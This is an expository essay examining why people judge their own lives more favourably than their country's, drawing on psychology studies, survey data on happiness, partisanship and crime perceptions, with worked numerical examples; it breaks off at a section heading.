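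In *Collectives Closer to the Self Are Anticipated to Have a Brighter Future*, Berntsen and Rubin (2024) propose that a group's future looks brighter the closer the group is to a person's identity. They asked 299 people to imagine events in the future of their country and their family, and to rate how central each group was to their identity. The more central the group, the more positive its imagined future. In another study, 310 people chose groups that were either highly central to their identity or barely so. Participants rated the futures of the central groups as more positive than negative, but did not do so for the less central groups.

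This is the best evidence against a strict division between self and group. If thinking about any group were enough to make the future look bad, the futures of the groups people care about most would look bad too. Chinese participants also identified strongly with their country, which fits the continuum because earlier research has linked strong national identification to imagining a more positive national future.

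However, closeness doesn't explain the whole pattern. People had no positive lean towards groups they barely identified with, but that alone would leave hopes and worries roughly balanced, so something else must make worries about the country outnumber hopes. Cause and effect could also be reversed, with people identifying with groups that seem to have good prospects and distancing themselves from those that don't. In most EU countries, people also rate Europe's economy above their own country's, although few would say they identify more with Europe.

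Berntsen and Rubin connect their results with self-enhancement, people's tendency to judge themselves, and what they identify with, more favourably than the evidence warrants. But the participants' ratings can't show that anyone's judgment was unwarranted, because a family may really have better prospects than a country, and its members can do more to improve them.

That last possibility is close to the explanation Hirst and Topçu favour, perceived control. People may imagine good events for themselves because they expect to bring them about, and bad events for the country because they doubt that anyone can prevent them. In Topçu and Hirst's study, Americans who believed that the nation had caused its past events imagined its future more positively. When Berntsen and Rubin had 306 people rate their own country, personal control also mattered, as did closeness and a belief in moral decline.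 Each accounted for a separate part of how positive the country's future seemed, so the explanations can all be partly right. But a belief in moral decline is itself a gloomy judgment of the country, so it does little to explain why people are gloomy about the country's future.

The Chinese data give less support to the control explanation. Wang and colleagues asked participants how far each event depended on the person or country concerned, on others, and on circumstances. Perceived control was about the same in the personal and national conditions, as the explanation predicts for people with no gap. Yet participants who saw more control did not generally imagine better events. The correlation was 0.31 for students imagining China's future, but only between 0.03 and 0.10 in the other three groups. Comparisons between countries also fit the explanation poorly. Mert and colleagues found that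 Americans credited their country with more control over its future than Chinese or Turkish participants did, but the Chinese participants were the most optimistic.

Another explanation is cultural scripts, which are shared expectations about which events normally happen and in what order. People asked about a typical life mention marriage, work and children, and most of the events are happy. When the question is about a typical country's history, they mostly mention wars and political conflicts. Someone who uses these expectations to imagine the future will picture a good life in a troubled country. Hirst and Topçu doubt that nations have a script in the strict sense, because a country doesn't pass through set stages as a person does. They suggest that people see national history as a cycle and expect more of what has already happened.

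If that were right, people's imagined national futures should resemble the past they remember. Yao's American results don't fit this well, since about half of the imagined future events were good whether participants had just listed mostly good or mostly bad past events. A general script about nations also can't explain why Chinese and American participants differ. And people don't always see a history full of wars as negative. According to Yao and colleagues, when Cyr and Hirst (2019) asked Americans, Britons and Indians to imagine the history of a fictional nation, most of the events were about war and politics, but participants rated them as positive overall. Perhaps they were thinking of victories and independence.

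The continuum is currently the best-supported explanation of why people are less optimistic about their country than about themselves. No explanation yet accounts well for why participants in many Western samples imagine more bad events than good ones, and part of that excess may come from the prompt.

### How easily the negative lean moves

People may list bad national events simply because they have heard about such events recently. If so, showing them good ones first should make their lists less negative. Peña and Rajaram (2026), in *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking*, tested this in four experiments with students at Stony Brook University in New York. Participants spent two minutes reading and rating examples of future events, then had five minutes to list worries about the future of the United States and five minutes to list things they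 were excited about.

In the first experiment, with 88 students, the negative lean appeared after neutral examples such as the discovery of an Inca gold coin. In the second, some of the 96 students read positive examples, such as a large fall in suicide rates. Some of them believed the examples came from other students. The third experiment did the same with negative examples, such as food shortages. Students listed more worries than hopes in every condition, and the type of example did not reliably change the size of the lean.

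Because groups of about 30 are too small to detect modest changes, Peña and Rajaram then tested 498 students. Worries exceeded hopes by 0.7 events after neutral examples, 1.0 after positive ones and 1.3 after negative ones. They again found no reliable difference between the groups.

These results count against the simplest version of the idea that people list whatever is fresh in memory. They are weak evidence about the effect of longer exposure, because two minutes of reading is very little compared with years of news. The researchers also excluded 233 of the 731 students they recruited for the last experiment, 123 of them for not rating the examples as intended. Those 123 may have included pessimists who belonged in the sample, such as any who doubted that "improvement in healthcare initiatives" was good news.

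Conversation may have more effect than reading. Peña and Rajaram mention an unpublished 2021 study in which people who imagined the country's future with a partner leaned more negative than people who worked alone.

### What a list of events leaves out

The lists don't record how likely people think each event is. Someone who types "war" may think it almost certain or very unlikely, and the coder counts one bad event either way. Yamashiro and colleagues acknowledge that their task can't separate events people expect from events that merely come to mind. The counts are also only loosely related to people's stated beliefs. Among the 912 participants in 2020, the share of good events in the nation's future correlated at 0.33 with hope for the nation and at −0.22 with the belief that it was in decline.

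Counting also gives a minor annoyance the same weight as a catastrophe, and it requires someone to decide which events are bad, so two people who expect the same future could get different scores. Hirst and Topçu point out that people who lived through the Second World War tend to see the bombing of Hiroshima as positive, while those born later see it as negative.

Even a reliable tendency to imagine bad events in a country's future would indicate decline only if it were stronger when the country's prospects were worse, and there is little evidence on whether it is. The share of good events in the nation's imagined future was 0.36 as pandemic restrictions began and 0.32 after most had ended, but the two samples differed too much in size, age and nationality for a close comparison. A proper test of accuracy would ask people how likely particular events are by a particular date, for themselves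 and for their country, and later check which happened.

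## When both judgments can be true at once

Suppose a country has 100 households. Over a year, 80 of them gain 1 unit of income each and the other 20 lose 10 each. If a pollster asks whether their own situation has improved, 80% can truthfully say yes. But the gains add up to 80 units and the losses to 200, so the households together have lost 120. People in the 80 households that gained can therefore be right to say that they are better off and the country is worse off.

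More generally, let each household's change be a number and the nation's change be the average of those numbers. The share of households reporting improvement depends only on whether each number is above zero, while the average also depends on how large the numbers are. If a share p of households gain g each and the rest lose l each, the average falls whenever

l / g > p / (1 − p)

When 80% of households gain, the right-hand side is 4, so each loss has to be more than four times as large as each gain. That can easily happen. If households start with similar incomes, and most get a 3% pay rise while a few lose 40% of their income, each loss is about 13 times as large as each gain. But the condition becomes harder to meet as the majority grows. When 95% gain, each loss has to be more than 19 times as large as each gain.

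The reverse can also happen. If 80 households each lose 1 unit and 20 each gain 10, most households are poorer, even though the country as a whole is 120 units richer.

The average is only one way to judge a country. The median household, the one in the middle when households are ranked by gain or loss, gained 1 unit in the first example. Two people could agree on all 100 numbers and still disagree about whether the country had improved, because one used the average and the other the median. Survey questions about "the country" rarely specify either.

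The example shows only that both judgments can be true. Anyone who uses it to defend the pessimists in a real country has to identify the households that lost and show that their losses were large enough to justify the pessimism.

### Other ways to be right about both

Both answers can also be true when one is about a level and the other about a trend. If every household's standard of living falls from 8.0 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale, everyone can truthfully say that their own life is good and that the country is getting worse. This explanation fails when people are asked whether their own lives are getting better or worse, since everyone would then have to report a decline.

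People may also think the country is doing badly because a minority they don't belong to is doing badly. If 80 households gain 1 unit and 20 lose 2, the average rises by 0.4, but someone who cares most about the worst off could still call it a bad year. That is a judgment about what matters, and you can't refute it with these figures. As Ritchie points out, people who aren't poor can coherently regard poverty as a national problem. She cites British polling from The Times in which 32% called immigration an important issue for the country and 4% called it important to them personally. Those two results are compatible, but they don't show that the 32% were right, because they would look the same if the news had greatly exaggerated the problem.

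Finally, a country can decline in ways that households don't yet feel. Everyone shares the same courts, public finances and climate, but a family that has never been to court may not notice that judges have started taking bribes. Similarly, if a government borrows 2 units per household, gives each household 1 to spend and wastes the rest, every household can report a better year, although each will eventually have to repay 2 units through taxes.

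People seldom count their country's politics or economy among the causes of their own happiness. Ipsos (2026) asked 23,268 adults in 29 countries how happy they were, then asked them to pick the three areas of life that contributed most. Only 2% of happy people picked their country's social and political situation, and 3% picked its economy. Among unhappy people the figures were 15% and 18%, compared with 57% who picked their own finances. Because people could pick only three areas, they may have left out others that also mattered, but less. Even so, a country's politics could probably get a good deal worse before most people rated their own lives lower.

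Eventually, though, the debt has to be repaid, and a ruined court system affects people who never expected to need it. Someone who thinks national decline will reach most households can still expect a good year for herself. She may also expect to be among the few who escape, but most people can't be right about that. Public goods therefore explain a gap in ratings of the present better than a gap in hopes for the distant future.

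### Where the two judgments conflict

"Most people are worse off than a year ago" is a claim about how many people are worse off, so the averaging argument doesn't apply to it. If more than half of people are really better off, everyone who makes this claim is wrong, including the 20 households in the first example that lost 10 units. They may have wrongly assumed from their own bad year that most others had one too. The claim is also false if 30% are better off, 30% are worse off and 40% have seen no change, because it requires more than half to be worse off.

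The error may be invisible in any one person's answers. A woman who says that she is better off and most people are worse off doesn't contradict herself, since she may be in the minority who are better off. An analyst can see the mistake only by adding up everyone's answers and finding that 80% of the population gave the same answers she did.

Surveys more often ask about "the country" than about "most people", which makes such mistakes hard to prove. For example, 60% of the Dutch called 2025 a bad year for their country, while 30% called it a bad year for themselves. The 60% were probably wrong if they meant that most Dutch people had had a bad year, but they may well have been right if they meant that the government had fallen and the country's problems had gone unsolved. To find out whether people were mistaken, a pollster would do better to ask about something countable, such as the share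 of households whose income had fallen.

The majority argument also depends on how accurately people report their own lives, though a large reported majority leaves more room for exaggeration than a narrow one. Suppose 80% say they are better off, but a fraction f of them are wrong, and nobody errs in the other direction. The true share is then 0.8 × (1 − f), which stays above one half as long as f is below 37.5%. If only 55% say they are better off, the majority disappears once about 9% of them are wrong.

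If people overrate their own lives enough, their judgment of the country could be the accurate one, and the gap would show how much they exaggerate. Constant exaggeration would matter less for measuring changes over time. If everyone always rated their own life one step too high, a half-step drop in the ratings would still reflect a real decline.

### Whether most people can reasonably rank themselves above average

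One common reason to suspect that people overrate their own lives is that self-enhancement seems widespread. In a much-cited 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 77% of Swedish participants thought they drove more safely than the median driver in the group. Only half of a group can be safer than its median driver, so it seems some of them must have been fooling themselves.

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argue that this doesn't follow. People are often unsure how good they are, and most can have sound reasons to think they are probably above average. An early version of the paper, *Overconfidence?* (2007), gives an example with three equally common types of driver. In a given period, low-skilled drivers have a 4/5 chance of causing an accident, medium-skilled drivers have a 2/5 chance, and high-skilled drivers never cause one. Drivers know these figures but not their own type,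 so each starts by assigning a 1/3 chance to each type.

After one period, 3/5 of all drivers have had no accident. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, tells each of them how likely it is that they are highly skilled:

(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3/5 + 1/3 × 1/5) = 5/9

So 60% of drivers correctly conclude that they are more likely than not to be in the top third. The other 40% correctly conclude that they have a 2/3 chance of being in the bottom third and no chance of being in the top third. Across all drivers, the average chance of being in the top third is 3/5 × 5/9, or 1/3, which matches the actual share. As with the 100 households, most people get modestly good news and a minority get much worse news.

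There is a limit to how many people can rationally be how confident. Suppose a fraction x of a population each believe that they have at least a probability q of being in the top y. If their beliefs are sound, at least q × x of the population should turn out to be there, and that can't exceed y. For probabilities above y, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, prove that the condition qx ≤ y is both necessary and sufficient for the beliefs to be compatible with rationality. It gives these limits:

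| Belief about oneself | Largest share who could rationally hold it |
|---|---|
| At least a 60% chance of being in the top half | 83% |
| At least an 80% chance of being in the top half | 62.5% |
| Certain to be in the top half | 50% |
| At least a 50% chance of being in the top 30% | 60% |

Svenson's Swedish result therefore doesn't prove error, because he didn't ask how sure people were. One of his American results is more suspicious, since 82.5% placed themselves in the top 30% for driving skill. That is too many if each meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, but they may have meant something else, such as that this was their most likely position.

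Two stricter tests use probabilities that people state themselves. When everyone states their chance of finishing in the top half, the average should be 50%. At least 80% of those who claim a chance of 80% or more should also finish in the top half. Benoît and colleagues applied both tests to 74 Carnegie Mellon students who were about to take an easy quiz, with payments designed to reward honest answers. The average stated chance was 67%, and only 58% of the students who claimed at least an 80% chance finished in the top half. These students were overconfident, or at least answered as if they were. A student who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average, so some may have overstated theirs because they enjoyed betting on themselves.

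Benoît and Dubra's result removes one bad argument that own-life ratings are inaccurate, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. To test expectations in a similar way, researchers could ask people for the probability that they will be better off in five years, then compare the average answer with the share who are. Benoît and Dubra assume that drivers know how skill is distributed in the population and are unsure only of their own place in it. That assumption looks doubtful for happiness, because most people have a fair idea of how happy they are and know much less about everyone else.

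### Guesses about other people's happiness

In *Perils of Perception 2016*, Ipsos asked people, most of them online, to guess what percentage of others in their country had said in a survey that, "taking all things together", they were very or rather happy. Ipsos compared the guesses with the actual answers, mostly from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's attitudes. This is a cleaner test than asking about "the country" because the guesses and the survey results both refer to the share of people who say they are happy.

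People guessed too low in all 32 countries and territories in Ipsos's results. The average guess was 44%, while the average actual figure was 86%. South Koreans were furthest off, guessing 24% when the actual figure was 90%. Our World in Data's *Collective pessimism and our inability to guess the happiness of others* (2017) notes that the highest guess, 60% in Canada and Norway, was below the lowest actual figure, 69% in Hungary.

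Some of the 90% may have said they were happy out of politeness. The World Values Survey interviewed South Koreans face to face in 2018, and the World Database of Happiness' *European/World Values Survey (2021)* (2021) gives the results for 1,245 adults. Only 4% called themselves very happy, but 85% chose the next answer, "quite happy". We would expect this if people found it embarrassing to admit unhappiness to a stranger and boastful to claim great happiness, but also if most were moderately content.

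Online surveys remove the interviewer, and Ipsos has put almost the same question to online samples since 2011. These are the results from the two rounds after the guesses, for countries that also appear in the guessing study:

| Country | Average guess, autumn 2016 | Figure Ipsos treated as correct | Online, March 2017 | Online, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 24% | 90% | 48% | 57% |
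| Hungary | 22% | 69% | 48% | 48% |
| Japan | 42% | 87% | 62% | 60% |
| Spain | 41% | 86% | 43% | 53% |
| Mexico | 43% | 94% | 43% | 67% |
| Great Britain | 47% | 92% | 71% | 78% |
| United States | 49% | 90% | 80% | 82% |

Measured against the online figures, the South Korean error shrinks from 66 points to between 24 and 33, while the American error shrinks only from 41 points to just over 30. The errors for Mexico and Spain almost vanish if we use the 2017 figures, but a 24-point jump in Mexican happiness within a year suggests that those figures aren't very reliable. Politeness may not explain the whole difference between online and face-to-face answers, because the samples also differ, and people who join online panels could be less happy than their neighbours. But most of the guesses came from online panels too, so the online figures are a fair comparison. South Korea's online figure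 was still only 57% at the start of 2026, compared with an average of 74% across 29 countries.

Politeness also can't fully explain the low guesses, because Ipsos asked respondents to guess what others had *said* about their happiness. Someone who thought that South Koreans claim to be happy out of politeness should have guessed a high number. Our World in Data similarly argues that the low guesses could be right about true happiness only if people misreport their own happiness while assuming that others don't. It adds that friends' ratings of a person's happiness correlate with the person's own, but this is weaker evidence, since friends could rank people's happiness correctly and still overrate everyone's.

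Another possible explanation is that people who are unsure of a percentage choose something near the middle. In the same study, respondents overestimated small percentages, such as the share of national income spent on health, and underestimated large ones, such as the share of households that own their home. This could explain why Canadians guessed 60% when the answer was over 80%. But it should not push guesses below 50% when the true figure is above 50%, and the average guess was below 50% in 25 of the 32 places. So people in most of these places do seem to believe that others are less happy than they say they are.

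But that is a mistake about other people's private lives. A South Korean who underestimates how many of her neighbours are happy may still be right about the country's courts or public debt.

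## What people draw on when they judge their country

When people judge their country, as Ipsos respondents did when they said that fewer than half of their compatriots were happy, they rely on acquaintances, the news and, often, their opinion of the government. Any of these can lead them to rate the country differently from their own lives, even if they answer both questions honestly.

### Estimating a country from the people one knows

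In *Social sampling explains apparent biases in judgments of social environments*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012) asked a representative sample of 1,646 Dutch people about ten characteristics, including income, health problems and number of friends. Participants gave their own position on a seven-level scale, then estimated what percentage of Dutch adults were at each level. Three months later, 1,416 people made the same estimates for their social circle, meaning adults they had met face to face at least twice that year.

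People seemed to know their own circles well. Because the sample represented the country, the circles taken together should have resembled it, and the reported ones did. The median correlation with the true national figures was 0.87 for the average reported circle and 0.57 for people's direct estimates of those figures. Some participants may still have misjudged their friends, since errors in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

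The same researchers' social sampling model describes how people might get from a fairly accurate picture of their circle to a less accurate one of the country. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp's *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment* (2018) illustrates it with a country where 60% of people vote for a red party and the rest for a blue one. A red voter has to estimate the red share:

- People mostly know others like themselves, a tendency called homophily, so 72% of her circle votes red.
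- She knows that her friends aren't typical, so she leaves out the tenth of her circle most like herself, all of them red voters. That leaves a sample in which 62 out of every 90 people, or 69%, vote red.
- Her memory is imperfect, and only nine tenths of the red voters in the sample come to mind. Her answer is therefore 0.9 × 69%, or 62%.

In general, the model's prediction is

estimate = recall probability × (people in the sample with the characteristic / people in the sample)

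The model has two adjustable parameters, the recall probability and the share of the circle the person keeps in the sample. Both are 0.9 in this example. A blue voter whose circle is 42% red goes through the same steps, leaving out blue voters instead, and answers 42%. The two voters live in the same country and reason the same way, but their answers differ by 20 points.

The model therefore predicts that people who are badly off will think more of the country is badly off. The Dutch data fit this prediction. People with more representative social circles also made more accurate national estimates, although the correlation was only 0.30.

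It also predicts that people will underestimate how well others are doing when most are doing well, and overestimate it when most are doing badly. Participants overestimated how many people had health problems or frequent conflicts with a partner. But they also overestimated how many had high personal incomes and a lot of wealth, so a habit of thinking the worst of other people's lives can't alone explain their errors.

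This is also evidence against vanity as the main explanation. If people underrated others to feel superior, they should do so most for the qualities they value most. Galesic and colleagues found only a weak relationship of that kind in Dutch, American and German data. How far people seemed to overrate their own position depended almost entirely on whether most of the population was doing well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. Each correlation comes from only about ten characteristics, but they agree closely.

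The social sampling model predicts average answers better than individual ones. Galesic and colleagues compared it with a rival model in which everyone draws on a sample of the whole population instead of their own circle. The social sampling model predicted the Dutch averages much better, but by one measure it fit only 53% of individuals better than the rival did, while the rival fit 45% better.

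### Why a prosperous circle can't produce a gloomy picture

The model can explain some of the low guesses about other people's happiness. Americans' average guess was 49%, compared with an online figure of 80%. Take a happy American whose circle is 85% happy. When Galesic and colleagues fitted the model to Americans' estimates for yes-or-no characteristics, the average recall probability was 0.86 and the average share of the circle kept was 0.77. With those values, she leaves out 23% of her circle, all of them happy, and guesses

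0.86 × (85 − 23) / 77 = 69%

That accounts for 11 of the 31 missing points. Even this modest pessimism depends on the wording of the question. If a pollster asks her what percentage of Americans are *un*happy, she forgets some of the unhappy people instead, and the model predicts an answer of 0.86 × 15/77, or 17%. The actual figure was 20%, so she would now be slightly too optimistic.

If nearly everyone a person knows is doing well, the model predicts that she will think most of the country is too. The model can't explain why so few Finns call the national economy good when most call their household finances good. Finns must be using information about something other than their acquaintances' finances, or judging the economy by a stricter standard. Many national questions are also about things people can't judge from the lives of those they know, such as the public debt or the honesty of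 judges.

Galesic and colleagues recognise the first limitation. They suggest adding news reports to the model as further examples in memory, weighted according to how much time a person spends on the news compared with talking to acquaintances. A person with contented acquaintances could then get a bleak view of the country from the news.

### Why people exempt those they know

People also judge acquaintances and strangers differently when asked how each group has changed. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) asked 283 people recruited online how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in 2005 and in 2020. Participants rated people in general 0.36 points lower for 2020 than for 2005.

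Part of that perceived decline came from the belief that younger people are worse than the older people they replace. The fairest comparison is therefore between ratings of the same individuals in both years. Participants thought that adults in general who were alive in both years had got worse by 0.15 points, but that those they knew personally in both years had improved by 0.23. They still rated the younger people who had entered their lives since 2005 below the older people who had left, though the difference was smaller than the one they saw in the population at large.

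Mastroianni and Gilbert explain the pattern by what people hear and remember. People hear mostly bad things about strangers, partly because the news concentrates on bad behaviour, and mostly good things about their friends. They also forget bad events faster than good ones.

A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose that every year a man hears of four good and six bad acts by strangers, and nine good acts and one bad one by friends. If his impression of each group is the number of good acts minus the number of bad ones, strangers score −2 and friends score 8. Fifteen years later, he has forgotten half the bad acts from that first year but only a fifth of the good ones, so in his memory strangers back then score 3.2 − 3, or 0.2, and friends score 7.2 − 0.5, or 6.7. Today's strangers still score −2 and today's friends 8, so strangers seem to have got worse and friends better, although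 neither group's behaviour has changed.

Mastroianni and Gilbert stress that this is only one possible explanation, and their experiment did not measure what participants had heard or forgotten. A simpler possibility is that people choose their company. Participants may have fallen out with people who became unkind between 2005 and 2020, which would have left those people out of the comparison.

Whatever the cause, people judge their friends, neighbours and colleagues favourably, as well as themselves. An explanation of the optimism gap based only on self-regard, or on the control people feel they have over their own lives, would not easily account for this.

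### Whether the news is gloomier than the economy

The news may make people too pessimistic about their country. But gloomy coverage may also accurately reflect bad conditions, so a good test has to compare the tone of the news with what was happening at the time.

Brookings' *Why are Americans so displeased with the economy* compared the tone of economic news with economic conditions from January 1980 to September 2023. It used a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco index that scores the tone of articles and editorials about the US economy in two dozen major newspapers. The researchers estimated how tone had historically varied with economic conditions, then identified when coverage was more negative than those conditions would predict. A follow-up, Brookings' *Is the economic news becoming more negative*, found that coverage had been more negative than predicted since 2018, and that the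 gap had been markedly larger since 2021.

The result depends on whether the researchers included the right conditions. If the statistical model left out something newspapers were responding to, justified bad news would look like bias. For example, a model that includes the inflation rate but not the price level would predict that the tone recovers as soon as inflation falls, even though households are still paying the higher prices.

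By contrast, *Bad News, Good News* (Gambetti, Maffei-Faccioli and Zoi, 2022) found no significant negativity bias in how three major American newspapers covered good and bad unemployment figures. Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, adds that negative coverage tends to increase months before unemployment does, probably because journalists talk to businesses and workers who notice trouble early. In that case, people who became gloomy after reading the papers would be responding to a real warning.

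The findings are compatible if coverage of unemployment has stayed fair while coverage of the rest of the economy has become more negative, or if the change is too recent to have much effect on an average over several decades. A change in tone that began in 2018 can't explain a gap that was already large in 1974 and 1996. It matters more for comparisons over time. If newspapers describe the same economy more negatively now than they did in 2010, and readers believe them, a low national rating is weaker evidence of a bad economy today than it was then.

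### How national ratings follow the presidency

Americans' views of their country also depend heavily on which party holds the White House. In January 2022, when Joe Biden was president, 10% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, according to Pew Research Center's *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (2026). In January 2026, under Donald Trump, 54% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats were satisfied. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

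Pew has asked this question since the early 1990s. The table shows the share of each party that was satisfied in the last survey before an election and in the first survey after the new president took office:

| New president | Republicans before | Republicans after | Democrats before | Democrats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 43% | 54% | 60% | 42% |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 18% | 13% | 6% | 31% |
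| Donald Trump, 2017 | 11% | 49% | 52% | 16% |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | 30% | 17% | 7% | 47% |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 10% | 65% | 38% | 12% |

Each time, the winning party's supporters became more satisfied and the losing party's less. The shift in the difference between them has also grown, from about 30 points in 2001 and 2009 to between 53 and 81 points in the three changes since. Pew moved from telephone to online surveys between 2018 and 2019, but each row compares two surveys of the same kind.

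Between Pew's surveys of early October and mid-November 2024, Republican satisfaction with the country rose from 10% to 35% and Democratic satisfaction fell from 38% to 24%. Conditions in the country can't have changed enough in those six weeks to explain this. Biden was still president, and the main change was that Trump had won the election. The shift may not have been only partisan loyalty, since someone who sincerely expects the next president to govern well has a reason to feel better about where the country is going. But that expectation is a forecast about a politician, and it is weak evidence about the present state of the country.

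### Separating conditions from party

Comparing how ratings change among each party's supporters can roughly separate the influence of conditions from that of partisanship. A change in conditions that everyone notices should move both groups' ratings in the same direction, while a change of president should move them in opposite directions. The average of the two changes then estimates the shared part, and half the difference between them estimates the partisan part.

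Between January 2022 and January 2026, satisfaction rose by 44 points among Republicans and fell by 21 among Democrats. The shared part, which is the average of the two changes, is a rise of 11.5 points. The partisan part, which is how far each party moved from that average, is 32.5 points. Even the shared part may be mostly political, because Republicans have reacted to Trump's victories more strongly than Democrats have. The same calculation for October 2024 to February 2025 gives a shared rise of 14.5 points. Satisfaction among all adults rose from 23% to 38% over that period, and anyone who saw only that figure might have thought the country had suddenly improved.

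A stable average can be just as misleading. Pew also asks each January whether the coming year will be better or worse than the last. The share of Americans who said "better" was 55% in both 2024 and 2025, but the Republican share rose from 43% to 89% and the Democratic share fell from 66% to 21%.

But people in both parties do respond to conditions when the presidency doesn't change. In the four weeks after mid-September 2008, as the financial crisis spread, satisfaction fell from 40% to 18% among Republicans and from 14% to 6% among Democrats. Between July and October 2013, when part of the federal government shut down, it fell by about half in both parties, from 14% to 7% among Republicans and from 39% to 20% among Democrats.

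People whose own party governs usually give the more informative ratings of their country. From March 2021 until the 2024 election, between 8% and 17% of Republicans in every Pew survey were satisfied with how things were going in the country. Their dissatisfaction was so constant that it seemed about as likely whether the country was doing well or badly. Democratic satisfaction varied more, falling from a high of 47% in March 2021 to a low of 24% in August 2022, while inflation was rising to its highest level in four decades. Democrats had a partisan reason to stay satisfied, so their disappointment is better evidence that something was wrong.

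But partisanship doesn't explain why the average is so low. Even when Biden was president, most Democrats were dissatisfied in every survey. The parties also differ little on some national questions. When Pew asked in April 2026 what the country would be like in 2050, 66% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats expected it to be more politically divided, and 51% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats thought the system of government would work worse than it does today. These answers can't mainly reflect opinions of the current president. They could still be wrong, because members of both parties may share a habit of expecting the worst.

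Pollsters could learn more by reporting ratings of the country separately for supporters and opponents of the government, as Pew does, and paying most attention to changes that appear in both groups. This matters especially for beliefs that people could check against records, such as those about crime, which also shift with the party in power.

### Whether own-life ratings have become partisan

So far, party loyalty seems to have only a small effect on how people rate their own lives. A larger effect would make those ratings less useful as a check on national ones. In Gallup's January 2026 poll, taken while Trump was president and analysed by Brookings, 3% of Democrats were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, but 80% were satisfied with their personal lives.

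Still, the parties have moved apart. In 2016 and 2017, 89% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats were satisfied with their personal lives, and by 2026 the difference had grown from 5 points to 12. Each Gallup poll covers about 1,000 adults, only a few hundred from each party, so some of that increase could be chance. Even if all of it is real, it is small compared with party differences on national questions, such as the 46 points in Pew's January survey.

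When a question mixes one's own life with society, the partisan gap falls between those for purely personal and purely national questions, or exceeds both. Only 24% of Democrats were satisfied with the opportunity to get ahead by working hard, compared with 85% of Republicans. That 61-point gap is the largest on record, and the next largest was 40 points in 2019. Someone answering this question may be thinking about her own career, her children's prospects or whether the economy is fair. The question about "overall quality of life" is similarly ambiguous. To get an own-life rating that is mostly free of politics, a survey needs to ask explicitly about the respondent's personal life.

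A party difference in personal satisfaction may reflect real differences in how satisfied people are. People can lose jobs or benefits because of government policy, and some may be less happy because they worry about politics. Others may use any question to protest. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the same people through an election. If satisfaction among the losing party's voters fell by the same amount whether or not their jobs, income or health had got worse, policy could not be the main reason.

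People's hopes for their own future are more sensitive to politics than their satisfaction with the present. Brookings notes that people have usually been more optimistic about their own futures when their party was in power, and that gains in one party have roughly offset losses in the other. In Gallup's latest results, optimism fell sharply among Democrats and independents without a matching rise among Republicans. The record low in Americans' personal hopes may therefore be partly a reaction to Trump's return, but a change of party in power hasn't usually lowered optimism this much overall.

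## Testing national pessimism against crime records

Beliefs about crime are easier to test than most judgments about a country. For decades, pollsters have asked Americans the same questions about crime in the nation and in their own area, and the federal government publishes yearly crime figures to compare with the answers.

### What Gallup asks and what the government counts

In most years, Gallup asks about 1,000 adults whether there is more or less crime than a year earlier in the United States and, in a separate question, in their own area. The order of these two matched trend questions varies. Gallup (2024) lists the national answers back to 1989 and the local ones back to 1972. Since 2000, Gallup has also asked a matched pair of level questions, about how serious the problem of crime is in the country and in the respondent's area.

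Interviewers don't offer "about the same" as an answer to the trend questions. In 2024 only 4% of people volunteered that answer about the country, so some who had no clear view probably picked a direction anyway.

The FBI adds up the offences that police forces record, from murder to car theft. This count misses crimes that nobody reports. Victims typically report fewer than seven in ten robberies and aggravated assaults, according to *Perception and Reality* (Lopez and Graham, 2026), a report for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank. The share of crimes that victims report also changes from year to year. If people call the police more often when they are worried about crime, public alarm could even raise the official count.

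The National Crime Victimization Survey avoids this problem by asking a representative sample of people aged 12 or older what crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. It can't cover murder, and it counts property crime only when the victim is a household. According to The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* (2026), the rate of violent crime excluding simple assault fell by 25% between 2024 and 2025, and the rate of property crime fell by 19%.

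The two official series can disagree. Gallup's *Smaller Majorities Say Crime In U.S. Is Serious, Increasing* noted that for 2023 the FBI reported a decrease in crime while the survey found no change. The survey also switched fully to a new questionnaire in January 2025, which makes its trend easy to misread. The new results give a rate of 25.7 violent victimizations per 1,000 people for 2025, and their own figures for 2024 add up to 28.7. By that measure, violent crime fell by 10%. Comparing the 2025 rate with the 23.3 that Lopez and Graham give for 2024 would instead suggest a 10% rise. The new questions, which the government designed to help people remember incidents, presumably pick up more of them.

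Murder statistics are the most reliable crime statistics. Few killings go unrecorded, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, publishes a separate count that closely matches the FBI's.

Gallup doesn't say which crimes it means, so whether respondents were wrong can depend on which crime series an analyst uses. In 2006, 68% said there was more crime and 16% said there was less. Property crime had fallen and violent crime had risen, so of the people who chose "more" or "less", 81% were wrong judged by property crime and 19% were wrong judged by violent crime. *Explaining Misperceptions of Crime* (Esberg and Mummolo, 2018) reports a similar contrast for that year, 82% against 27%.

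### The gap between the country and the neighbourhood

In October 2025, 49% of Americans called crime in the United States an extremely or very serious problem, while 12% said the same about crime in their own area, according to Gallup's *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025). That 37-point gap was smaller than the average of 43 points since 2000, which Frank Newport reports in Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*.

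Both answers could be right, since a country's serious crime problem can be concentrated in a few places. Answers about whether crime is rising are harder to reconcile. In a September 2025 NPR/Ipsos poll, described in The Independent's *Americans think crime is increasing across the nation*, 48% said crime had increased nationwide, 34% said it had increased in their state, and 23% said it had increased in their own city or community. If crime were rising across much of the country, a fair number of people should see it where they live. Most people might not see a rise confined to a few places, but the official figures for 2025 show no national rise.

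### How often the majority was right

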